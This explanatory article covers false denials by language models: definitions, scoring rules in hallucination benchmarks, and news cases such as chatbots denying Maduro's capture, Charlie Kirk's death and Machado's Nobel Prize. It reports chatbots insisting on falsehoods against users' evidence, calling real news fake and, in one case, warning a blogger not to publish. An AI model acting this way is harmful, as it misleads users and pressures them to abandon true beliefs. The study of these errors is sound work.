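# False denials of existence by language models

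## What a false denial is

A false denial is a language model's statement that a real person, event, publication or other thing does not exist or did not happen. It is the reverse of the better-known error in which a model invents something and presents it as fact. For example, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in a raid in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A few hours later, on the morning of 3 January, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," adding that there had been no invasion and no capture. The exchange appears in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

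### Basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on top of these models. The training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, so it had no account of the raid unless it searched the web.

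A model that only predicts words makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers tune the model to follow instructions, then adjust it using human feedback. More recently, they have also rewarded it for answers that a program can check. Post-training also teaches a model when to refuse, hedge or correct the user.

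Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper that OpenAI hosts, uses the word for plausible falsehoods, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) uses it for any output that diverges from a reference picture of the world. A false denial is a hallucination under both definitions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied, and treats factual error as a separate problem. It gives the example of a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after Paris has hosted the 2024 Games. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination.

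It isn't clear whether the Maduro reply passes that test. "Maduro is president of Venezuela" would pass because it was once true. "The United States has not invaded" is harder to excuse, because no text from before September 2024 could support a claim about January 2026. Because the word is so loose, the narrower term "fabrication" is useful for cases where a model invents a thing, or details about it, and presents the invention as fact.

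Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as a response that refrains from directly answering the question, including both "I don't know" and replies that point out what is unanswerable in the question. This definition covers hedges, which express uncertainty without saying that the thing is unreal, and denials such as "there was no such person", which also withhold the fact that the user wanted. It can also cover refusals, which decline to engage with the request whether or not the model could answer it, though they treat refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright as a different subject. A test that records only whether a model abstained will therefore count an honest admission of ignorance and a false denial as the same result.

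In a rebuttal, the model tells the user that something they said or assumed is wrong. A false denial is also a rebuttal when it answers a presupposing question, which takes X's existence for granted, such as "When did X found the school?" If the user instead asks an existence question, such as "Was there a botanist called X?", a false denial is a wrong answer but not a rebuttal, because the user hasn't assumed that X existed.

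### The possible responses

Suppose a user asks where a little-known botanist studied. She may be real, with a few pages about her in a regional archive, or the name may come from a source that made her up.

| Response | The botanist is real | The botanist is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right university | Correct | Cannot arise |
| Names a university where she did not study | Error: fabricated detail | Error: fabricated detail about a person who never lived |
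| "I don't know of this person" | No false statement, though a loss if the model could have recalled her | Appropriate |
| "I can't discuss this person" | No false statement; the user learns nothing | No false statement; the user may infer that she is real |
| "No such person exists" | Error: false denial | True |

One of the three new tests that Bang and colleagues introduce consists only of questions about things that do not exist, so it belongs wholly to the right-hand column. As an example of the fabrications such questions can produce, they show a model praising the collection of Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. Their ideal model would recognise that it lacks information and refrain from answering, which is a weaker demand than saying that the shop does not exist.

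The denial is the only response in the table that is false in one column and true in the other. A model that denied every unfamiliar name would be right about all the invented botanists and wrong about all the obscure real ones, so it would score perfectly if tested only on invented names. Two measures account for the errors on real names. The false denial rate is the share of questions about real things that a model answers by denying that they exist. Selectivity is the rate at which a model denies invented things minus the rate at which it denies real ones. For example, a hypothetical model that denies 90% of invented names and 60% of real ones has a selectivity of 30 percentage points. One that denies 50% and 5% has a higher selectivity, 45 points, even though it denies fewer invented names.

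A false denial adds a false statement to a text, whereas an omission only leaves something out. False denials therefore fit badly into the statistical comparison in *The evolution of large language models and their impact on animal sciences*, which likens hallucinations to false positives and omissions to false negatives. Reiter (2026), in *Don't ignore omissions*, gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor that he feels hot all the time. A summary of the consultation that leaves this out contains an omission, which could lead to a misdiagnosis. A summary stating that he had no such complaint would contain a false denial, and a doctor reading it would have even less reason to ask him again.

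### "No record" and "does not exist"

Going from "I have no record of X", which is a claim about the model, to "X does not exist", which is a claim about the world, requires the further premise that the model would recall X if X existed. Sometimes that premise is sound. A model can safely reject a question about a US president named Thornbury, because the list of presidents is short, complete and repeated many times in the training text. There is no such list for botanists, journal articles or episodes of old sitcoms.

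A rough calculation shows how little a blank proves. By Bayes' rule, the odds that X is real after a failed recall are

odds beforehand × P(no recall if X is real) ÷ P(no recall if X is invented).

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Even the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first. If models likewise fail to recall 30% of real people and all invented ones, and nine in ten of the people users ask about are real, then a failure to recall someone lowers the odds that the person is real from 9:1 to 2.7:1, a probability of about 73%. If a model denied the existence of everyone it failed to recall, nearly three-quarters of its denials would be false.

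The 30% is only a stand-in. The real chance of a blank could be lower, because Calderon and colleagues credit a model with a fact only if it does well on four differently worded questions, and recognising that a person exists is presumably easier than recalling where she studied. It could also be higher, because plenty of real people have no Wikipedia page. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. With a 10% chance of a blank, the probability that the person is real is still 47%, so a denial would be wrong nearly half the time.

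In practice, the two claims can be hard to tell apart. The pseudonymous blogger shubhamg, in *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 about a real but obscure episode of the sitcom *Frasier*. In two or three of five tries, the reply contained the words "There's no episode I know of where…". Those words literally describe the model's memory, but the blogger classifies them under "That never happened", and many users would probably read them that way too.

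Something similar may happen with medical software. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI systems that support clinical decisions, proposes that clinicians take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, and do so more readily the more they trust the system. This proposal is theoretical and concerns alerts rather than chatbots. Still, "no record" will sound much like "no such thing" to a user who believes that a model has read everything. An honest abstention is therefore better if it adds that the information may be missing only from the model.

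### Three routes to a false denial

Sometimes a model denies that something exists because it never learned of it. Calderon and colleagues call such gaps "empty shelves". They test for them by giving a model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before a fact, sometimes with a question added at the end, and checking whether the model can supply the fact. On this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Ignorance should therefore seldom explain false denials of things that Wikipedia covers and that predate the cutoff. It is still the obvious explanation for events after the cutoff, such as Maduro's capture, and a likely one for people about whom little has been written.

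In other cases the model did learn of the thing but fails to recall it, or recalls it and then overrides it. Calderon and colleagues call failures of recall "lost keys", and they found that obscurity affects recall much more than storage. In the strongest models, the gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points for storage, but often more than 25 for recall. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. The study cannot show how often a failure of recall leads to a denial, because its graders had no separate label for denials.

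The *Frasier* replies come closer, since other samples from the same batch retrieved the episode. The blogger's tests also produced what looks like an override. When the user misstated who breaks the White Witch's wand in the Narnia stories, the model rightly rejected the claim, but in three of five tries it also denied that anyone breaks the wand. With only five tries per question, the tests show little more than that these things happen.

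Finally, the developer may have suppressed the subject through post-training or a filter that blocks certain replies before they reach the user. Suppression often produces a refusal, such as "I can't discuss this", which is not a false denial because it makes no claim about whether the subject exists. A reply becomes a false denial when it states that the event never took place or that the person is not real. The model may still be able to recall the event or person, so the calculation about blank memories does not apply.

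A single reply rarely shows why a model denied that something exists. If the model recalls the thing when asked again, given more context or allowed to reason, then it had learned of it. If it still denies the thing exists, either ignorance or suppression could be the cause. These causes need different fixes. Calderon and colleagues suggest larger models or more training data for "empty shelves" (facts the model never learned) and better post-training for "lost keys" (facts it learned but fails to recall), while suppression is a policy that someone would have to change.

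### The phrase "negative hallucination"

Some writers call a false denial a "negative hallucination", but the phrase has no settled meaning. The encyclopedia entry *Negative Hallucination* traces it to an 1890 article by Freud, who took the idea from the hypnotist Hippolyte Bernheim. It meant that a subject under suggestion fails to see a person or thing that is there. Hypnosis researchers still use it this way. In *Hypnotic Olfactory Hallucinations*, a positive hallucination is smelling an odour that is absent, and a negative one is smelling nothing when an odour is present.

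The nearest equivalent in AI research is the negative hallucination, in which a model that answers questions about images fails to see an object in the picture. The name varies between papers. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) calls these errors false negatives. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, use "target omission", as when a model misses vehicles entering a car park, and Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, use "omission hallucination". *FINER* (2026), however, uses "negative" for questions whose right answer is "No", so the error it studies is a false yes. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) covers a different problem, which is how well models detect hallucinations in sentences that contain a "not".

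Si and colleagues describe an image model that answers "no" when asked whether there is a spoon in a picture of a person holding one, even though its attention maps show that it had picked out the right region. They conclude that the model gave the visual evidence too little weight and so inferred absence. They also tried a common remedy for hallucination on one image model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and it reduced omissions but increased fabrications. More evidence is needed before applying these findings to text models, because an image model can check the whole picture for a spoon, while a text model asked about a botanist has only its incomplete memory of the world.

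### What a false denial can cost

The most direct harm to users is that they may abandon a true belief. The blogger shubhamg suggests that wrongful contradictions persuade people because they assume a model that contradicts them has information they lack. The reply may also offer a reason for the user's supposed mistake. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT's answer about Maduro blamed sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. CJR worries that such replies could persuade users that someone has manipulated them. That concern is reasonable, though it is based on one incident and the effect has not been measured.

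A person whose existence a chatbot denies may never find out. An editor who asks about an unfamiliar author and reads that no such author exists may just move on to the next name. By contrast, when ChatGPT in 2023 falsely described the Australian whistleblower Brian Hood as one of the culprits in a bribery scandal, he had an accusation to contest, and he threatened to sue for defamation.

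## How scoring rules treat a denial

A test will reveal that a chatbot denies the existence of real authors only if it includes real authors and its graders record denials separately. Common tests rarely do both. Some contain no real items, some check only the claims a reply makes, and others put a false denial in the same category as a wrong date or an "I don't know".

### Tests made only of invented things

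Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) built one such test in *HALOGEN*. They drew up 1,500 pairs of well-known people whose lifetimes did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asked models to describe each pair's famous meeting. A second language model, known as an LLM judge, decided whether each reply confirmed or denied the meeting. A reply counted as a hallucination if it confirmed the meeting or otherwise failed to abstain.

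A model that denied every meeting, including the real one between Elvis Presley and Richard Nixon in 1970, would get a perfect score. A model could have any false denial rate from 0 to 100% and still get a perfect score on this task or on the HalluLens questions about nonexistent things.

*PhantomBench* (2026) found that models that often abstain on invented concepts also tend to abstain relatively often on real ones.

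Some grading prompts also make it hard to count denials afterwards. The prompt in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) has only two labels, "hallucination" for a reply that gives a specific value, such as a city or a first name, and "refusal" for practically everything else. A denial such as "she never existed" would therefore get the same label as "I don't know" or "I can't discuss that".

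### Measures that check only the claims made

FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues published in 2023, is meant for long answers such as biographies. A program splits the biography into short factual claims and checks each one against a trusted source. Ravichander and colleagues apply it to biographies of 682 people. Their hallucination score for a reply is

unsupported claims ÷ all claims in the reply,

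averaged over the replies in which the model did not abstain.

Facts that the biography omits count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Suppose a novelist wrote four novels, and a model makes 19 true claims about her that mention only three of the novels. Its hallucination score is 0%. If the model adds "she wrote no other novels", one claim in 20 is false and the score rises to 5%. A wrong birth year would raise the score by the same amount.

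If the model denies that the novelist existed, its score depends on whether the program that detects abstentions counts the denial as one. If it does, the reply is left out of the average, so a model could deny that half of the 682 people existed and still get a good hallucination score based on the other half. Otherwise, the reply counts as an answer with one claim, which is false, and gets a hallucination score of 100%.

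Ravichander and colleagues reduce the problem with two further measures. The response ratio is the share of prompts on which the model does not abstain. The utility score is zero when the model abstains but should have answered, and otherwise equals the share of the model's claims that the source supports. A denial that the novelist exists therefore scores zero however the program classifies it. But an honest "I don't know" also scores zero, so the utility score can't distinguish the two.

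A program that splits a reply into claims can also drop a denial. *VISTA* (2025), which uses a similar method on conversations, reports that the splitting step sometimes dropped an explicit abstention because it contained so little factual content. "She never existed" is probably less likely to be dropped than "I have no record of her", because it is a factual claim, but this is only a guess, since the *VISTA* example was a refusal to reveal passwords.

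### Where "there is no such person" falls in SimpleQA

Other tests use short questions with one right answer. The best known is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, such as whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. An LLM judge compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A question entered the set only if two people independently reached the same answer. Almost every question is therefore about something real, so a reply that denies the thing exists is almost always false.

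The grading instructions include a sample question about the names of Barack Obama's children and list "Barack Obama does not have any children" as an incorrect reply. A reply counts as not attempted only if it lacks the important information and doesn't contradict the reference answer. "I don't know" meets both conditions. A false statement is still incorrect when hedged, as in "it may be the case that Obama's child is named James."

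"There was no linguist called Bernard Comrie" denies the existence of the person named in the question, whereas the Obama reply denies the thing that the user asked for. The reference answer is "Akiko Kumahira", and the denial contradicts it only by implication, since a man who never existed could not have married her. Even so, the natural reading of the instructions is that the reply should be graded "incorrect". "I have no record of a linguist with that name" would count as not attempted, because it contradicts nothing.

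SimpleQA's written rule does not reward false denials, but it groups them with other incorrect answers, such as invented spouses and wrong dates, so the incorrect share does not show how common they are. Because the questions are about real things, a researcher could easily get a false denial rate by regrading stored replies with one extra label. Measuring selectivity would require a new set of invented names.

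LLM judges do not always follow the rule. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart to SimpleQA, found that SimpleQA's grading prompt led judges to mark too many answers "not attempted". One question asked for the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award. The correct answer was the soprano Sumi Jo. A model replied that it was difficult to give the name because there were "no clear records". That claim is false, but the judge marked the reply "not attempted".

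One team added counter-examples to the judge's prompt so that false claims about missing records would count as incorrect. On one model's output, the judge's agreement with human experts about which replies were incorrect and which were not attempted rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. Some of that gain came from better grading of irrelevant answers and garbled text, which the new prompt also covered. It is not known how much came from better grading of the false claims.

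Other researchers have adapted the three grades. Under the prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a reply is incorrect if it "adds a false claim", which makes the treatment of denials clearer than in the original. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the "not attempted" grade but reports its share as the "hedging rate". That rate also includes refusals and any denials that the judge wrongly graded "not attempted".

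### AA-Omniscience and the size of the difference

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 harder questions from fields such as law, health and software, and adds a fourth grade for partial answers. A reply is incorrect if it "contradicts or differs in meaning from" the reference answer. The "not attempted" grade is only for a model that refuses, omits the answer, says that it does not know, or needs more context or tools.

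One sample question asks which county contained the farm at issue in an Arkansas case, *Loveless v. Diehl*. The answer is Faulkner County. The reply "There is no such case" differs in meaning from that answer, so the judge should mark it incorrect. But the reply also omits the answer, which could lead a judge to choose "not attempted". None of the worked examples in the prompt contains a denial that would show which grade is right.

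The choice has a large effect on the scores. The main one, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect replies divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and gives 400 correct answers, 200 wrong answers, 200 honest abstentions and 200 false denials. If the judge marks the denials incorrect, the index is 0 and the hallucination rate is 67%. If the judge marks them as not attempted, the index is 20 and the rate is 33%. For comparison, the best of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 had an index of 4.8.

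### The case for rewarding abstention

A simpler scoring method gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in September 2025, argues that this method rewards guessing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

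A later article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how scoring only accuracy can discourage a useful fix. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

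Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. Answering then pays on average when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 and at 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The 2026 article puts the same rule another way, with 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error.

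Stating the rule does not guarantee that models will follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models at a threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so abstention depended much more on the wording than on the threshold.

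### When a denial earns the credit for abstaining

The penalty rule is sound for the choice between guessing and admitting ignorance, but it doesn't specify which replies count as abstentions. Kalai and colleagues give "I don't know" as their example, and they acknowledge in their 2025 paper that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. If a grader counts denials as abstentions, false denials also receive the reward meant for honesty.

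Suppose a test mixes real and invented names. Denying an invented name earns 1 point, and "I don't know" always earns *t*. A model meets an unfamiliar name that has probability *u* of being invented. If a false denial shares the abstention grade, denying earns

*u* × 1 + (1 − *u*) × *t*

on average. That is more than *t* whenever *u* is above zero. With a threshold of 0.75 and only a 10% chance that the name is invented, denial earns 0.775 and honesty earns 0.75. The best policy is to deny every unfamiliar name.

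If a false denial counts as an error instead, denying earns only *u*, or 0.1 in this example. It beats "I don't know" only when the model assigns a probability above 75% to the name being invented. The penalty rule therefore works for denials as long as graders treat a denial as an answer that can be wrong.

Many tests also give a denial and an "I don't know" the same credit on invented items, so the two replies score the same whether the item is real or invented. Such a test doesn't favour denial, but developers who train a model towards its score don't reward the honest "I don't know" over a denial.

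*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the shared grade matters. The study tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features from wiki pages created after March 2025. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B replied that the armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. The correct answer is 4. An LLM judge labelled each reply as an abstention, a premise denial (a claim that something named in the question does not exist) or an attempted answer.

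Thirteen of the models could answer with or without reasoning first. When they had no documents to consult, reasoning significantly reduced honest abstention in eight and significantly increased it in none. The lost abstentions most often became denials. Thakur and colleagues then repeated the analysis with denials counted as abstentions. This changed their findings about reasoning and newer models, but not their results on the benefits of looking up documents. A study's conclusion about whether reasoning makes models more honest can therefore depend on how it classifies denials. However, the evidence comes from one game, and the prompt did not warn models that the game might contain newer items.

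Abstention grades can be imprecise even when no denials are involved. Moon compared an LLM judge with a simple rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the rule counted 1%.

### A test with real and invented names

With both kinds of name in a test, selectivity is easy to compute:

selectivity = (invented items denied ÷ all invented items) − (real items denied ÷ all real items),

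where the second fraction is the false denial rate.

Suppose two models are each given 100 invented names and 100 real ones, and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether each person exists.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials of invented names | 95 | 85 |
| Denials of real names | 30 | 2 |
| Error rate on invented names alone | 5% | 15% |
| Correct replies to all 200 questions | 82.5% | 91.5% |
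| False denial rate | 30% | 2% |
| Selectivity | 0.65 | 0.83 |

A test of only invented names would rank A first, with a third of B's errors. The full test ranks B first. A correctly denies ten more invented names than B, but it also wrongly denies 28 more real ones.

Selectivity runs from −1 to 1, and a model that denies everything or nothing scores 0. Medical statisticians call the same quantity Youden's index and use it to judge diagnostic tests. When half the items are real and every reply is a yes or a no, the share of correct replies is always (1 + selectivity) ÷ 2, so the two summary measures in the table had to agree.

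### Why the mix of real and invented items matters

Most tests contain a far higher share of invented names than users' questions do. Suppose an editor has 1,000 references to check, of which 20 are invented. A checker catches 95% of the invented ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones, which gives it a selectivity of 0.90. It flags 19 invented references and 49 real ones, so only 28% of its 68 warnings are right.

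If *b* is the share of references that are invented, *s* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* its false denial rate, the share of warnings that are right is

*b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

If half the references were invented, 95% of the same checker's warnings would be correct. A developer who tested it on such a mix would therefore get a much better impression of it than the editor would.

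If models A and B deny references at the same rates as names, they would differ even more on the editor's list. A would catch 19 of the invented references but reject 294 real ones, so only 6% of its denials would be right. B would catch 17 and reject about 20 real ones, so 46% of its denials would be right. A would therefore catch two more invented references than B but wrongly reject about 274 more real ones. The editor should prefer A only if letting one invented reference through is worse than wrongly rejecting about 137 real ones. That might be true for some legal or medical work, but the editor can't judge that from a score on invented items.

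### What a sound test would report

Selectivity alone is not enough to compare models that can also abstain. Suppose a third model, C, denies 60 of the 100 invented names, denies none of the real ones and replies "I don't know" to the other 140 questions. Its selectivity is 0.60, which is lower than A's, although C never makes a false statement. A fair comparison therefore needs the rates of denial, hedging, refusal and attempted answers, separately for real and invented items.

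Graders can apply such labels fairly easily. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) gives its LLM judge six labels: a substantive answer, an explicit refusal, rejection of the entity or premise, uncertainty, claimed inability, and other. In Thakur and colleagues' simpler scheme, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled replies. Most disagreements involved replies that first admitted ignorance and then made a denial.

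A test needs an explicit rule for replies like the copper armour answer, which denied that the item exists but also gave a number. Thakur and colleagues count it as a denial. Under the six-label prompt it would be a substantive answer, because the rejection label is reserved for replies that supply no answer. The first rule is better for measuring false denials, since the user still reads that the armour does not exist.

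The real and invented items also need to match in subject, wording and obscurity. If the real names are all famous, the false denial rate will be close to zero even for a model that denies every obscure person. If the invented names look odd, a model can spot them by their form and achieve high selectivity without knowing who is real. As a similar precaution, Thakur and colleagues generated their answerable and unanswerable questions with the same procedure, removed giveaway words such as "new" and "recently", and chose the question-writing model whose two sets were hardest to tell apart by wording.

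## Chatbots that denied recent events

Many of the best-known false denials are chatbot replies posted by people who had asked about the news. Most concern events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and several come from systems that could search the web.

### Bing and the year 2022

In February 2023, a user asked the chatbot that Microsoft was testing in its search engine, Bing, where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing nearby. The film had opened the previous December, but the chatbot replied that it was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. According to Fortune (2023), it added, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user said that a phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone was faulty or that the user had changed the date by accident.

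The chatbot had the current date, so a lack of current information is a poor explanation for its error. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* reports that it gave the right date when asked directly. Its first mistake was to put February 2023 before December 2022. It defended that mistake in later replies, even claiming that the year was 2022. In the exchange that Fast Company Middle East quotes, it cited its access to "the web, the news, the calendar, and the time" as evidence for that year. Microsoft responded to this and other odd conversations by restricting how people could use the chatbot.

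### Meta AI and the attempt on Donald Trump's life

In July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally. *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, by Meta's vice-president for global policy, Joel Kaplan, explains why the company's assistant handled the subject badly. Meta first programmed it to give a generic reply to questions about the shooting, so some users reported that it refused to discuss the event. After Meta updated the replies, the assistant still gave wrong answers in what Kaplan calls "a small number of cases", sometimes asserting that the shooting had not happened.

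The generic reply was a refusal and contained no false claim. Nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that Meta told the assistant to deny the shooting, so the denials look like a separate fault. Kaplan calls them hallucinations. He says breaking news is difficult because the model's training data predate the event and because early public discussion is full of confusion, which in this case included many claims that the attempt never took place. That confusion would matter only if the assistant was drawing on recent posts or pages, and Kaplan does not say whether it was.

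### Grok and Perplexity after Charlie Kirk's death

In September 2025, a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk. As videos of the shooting spread on the social network X, a user asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether Kirk could have survived. Grok replied, "Yes, he survives this one easily," according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. CBS News found a dozen posts from the following day in which Grok said Kirk was alive. In other posts, Grok called the FBI's reward offer a hoax.

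Perplexity, an AI search company, also ran a bot on X. That bot described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that someone had fabricated a White House statement about Kirk's death. Perplexity told CBS News that the bot lacked improvements the company had made elsewhere, and removed it from X. X did not answer CBS News's questions.

S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that chatbots base their answers on what is likely rather than on verified reports. He suggested that if enough text questions a death, a chatbot may pick up some of that doubt. Sundar was explaining chatbots in general, not reporting a finding about Grok. If he is right, access to live posts can cause false denials as well as prevent them.

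### Gemini 3 and the date

Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had access a day early and told the model that the date was 17 November 2025. The model, whose training data ran only through 2024, accused him of trying to trick it. According to a BusinessGhana article based on Karpathy's posts, he then showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

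Karpathy eventually noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including the delay of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and apologised.

It is reasonable for a model to treat screenshots and search results differently, because a user can forge a screenshot, while search results come from a tool that the developer controls. That would justify a reply such as "I can't check these images," but not calling them fakes. In this case the denial led the model into the more familiar kind of hallucination, since the "dead giveaways" were fabricated details about real images.

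### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Perplexity, like ChatGPT, failed Wired's test on 3 January 2026. It replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that no invasion of Venezuela had resulted in Maduro's capture. It attributed contrary claims to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR calls the reply technically accurate because it also said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". That seems too generous, since the opening statement about the invasion was undated and false.

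Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right. The raid had happened only hours earlier, too recently to be in their training data, so both must have looked it up.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to spend less computing power on the question, so the answer could have been based on old data.

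ChatGPT's answer soon changed. Marcus tried it a couple of hours later and concluded that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT Wired's question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. The same day, Republic World (2026) published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok in which most described the capture accurately.

A day later, ChatGPT 5.2 denied a related fact, that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2025. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT why she had won. ChatGPT replied that she "did not receive the Nobel Peace Prize" and that Earp was probably thinking of the Sakharov Prize, a human-rights award from the European Parliament. When Earp pasted in a sentence from that week's *New York Times* that mentioned the Nobel,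 ChatGPT called it "factually wrong" and said that the newspaper should correct it.

### Later cases in 2026

Some denials continued long after the event. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April 2026 post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, includes an exchange in which ChatGPT maintained that Maduro was still in power in Caracas. The blogger listed sources that had reported his capture, including CNN, Al Jazeera and the Library of Congress. ChatGPT replied that the list "does not correspond to reality" and suggested that the error came from spoofed pages, vandalised Wikipedia articles or AI-generated search summaries. In its replies, ChatGPT cited no page that it had looked up.

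*ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, by the blogger abewontbesilent, describes a similar argument with ChatGPT in the same month about who was mayor of New York. ChatGPT said it was Eric Adams, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January. It eventually conceded, but when the blogger showed it the finished essay about the argument, it again denied that Mamdani was mayor and warned against publishing the piece.

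In March, Grok told users that a real photograph of a fire near Glasgow Central Station was AI-generated, as Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports. This is a borderline case because Grok did not deny that a fire had occurred, though a user who had seen only the picture might have concluded that none had.

Not every test on breaking news in 2026 produced a denial. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* asked about the reported death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. ChatGPT gave a full timeline but added speculation that went beyond the search results, and Gemini got some details wrong, such as the time of the strike. The prompt's wording may have helped prevent a denial by encouraging a search. It mentioned "the last 48 hours", asked which sources confirmed the death and gave the day's date, whereas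 Wired's question about Maduro asked only why something had happened.

### Cutoff or search?

Wired called the wrong answers about Maduro "expected behavior" because of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and reminded readers that AI platforms are likely to be stuck in the past. The Tow Center disagreed, arguing in CJR that a cutoff would make a chatbot wrong every time, whereas ChatGPT answered correctly two days later. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days, so the difference must have been whether it searched.

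Chatbots do not search the web for every question, because searching costs money and slows the reply. The platforms use automated routing to determine, from the prompt and its context, whether the model should answer from memory or use a tool. OpenAI says in its marketing that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask." CJR points out that the companies do not disclose how the routing works and that it probably changes often.

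Questions about surprising news are inherently hard to route. Whether a question needs a search depends on whether the world has changed since the cutoff, which the model cannot tell from memory. "Who is president of Venezuela?" had the same answer for more than a decade, so memory might look sufficient. A question about American forces seizing the president might look like a hoax or a trick, and Perplexity's "likely fraud" flag suggests that this can happen. If so, the more startling a true event is, the more likely the system is to skip the search that would confirm it. Perplexity did not say this, but it is consistent with the company's explanation.

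The Tow Center's comparison is weaker if OpenAI fixed the Maduro question by hand within hours, as Marcus suspected, because the correct answer on 5 January would then not show that the ordinary routing was inconsistent. Earp's experience is compatible with such a fix, since ChatGPT denied Machado's prize a day after it had answered correctly about Maduro. But even a manual fix would have worked by getting the system to search, so it would not support the claim that the cutoff made the error unavoidable. Claude and Gemini are better evidence against that claim because they searched on the first day.

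Marcus blames a more basic flaw. He argues that language models correlate words and have no stable picture of the world that they can revise, so developers keep patching one error after another. This may explain why a model without search has no information about the raid, but it does not explain why two products built on language models answered correctly and two others did not.

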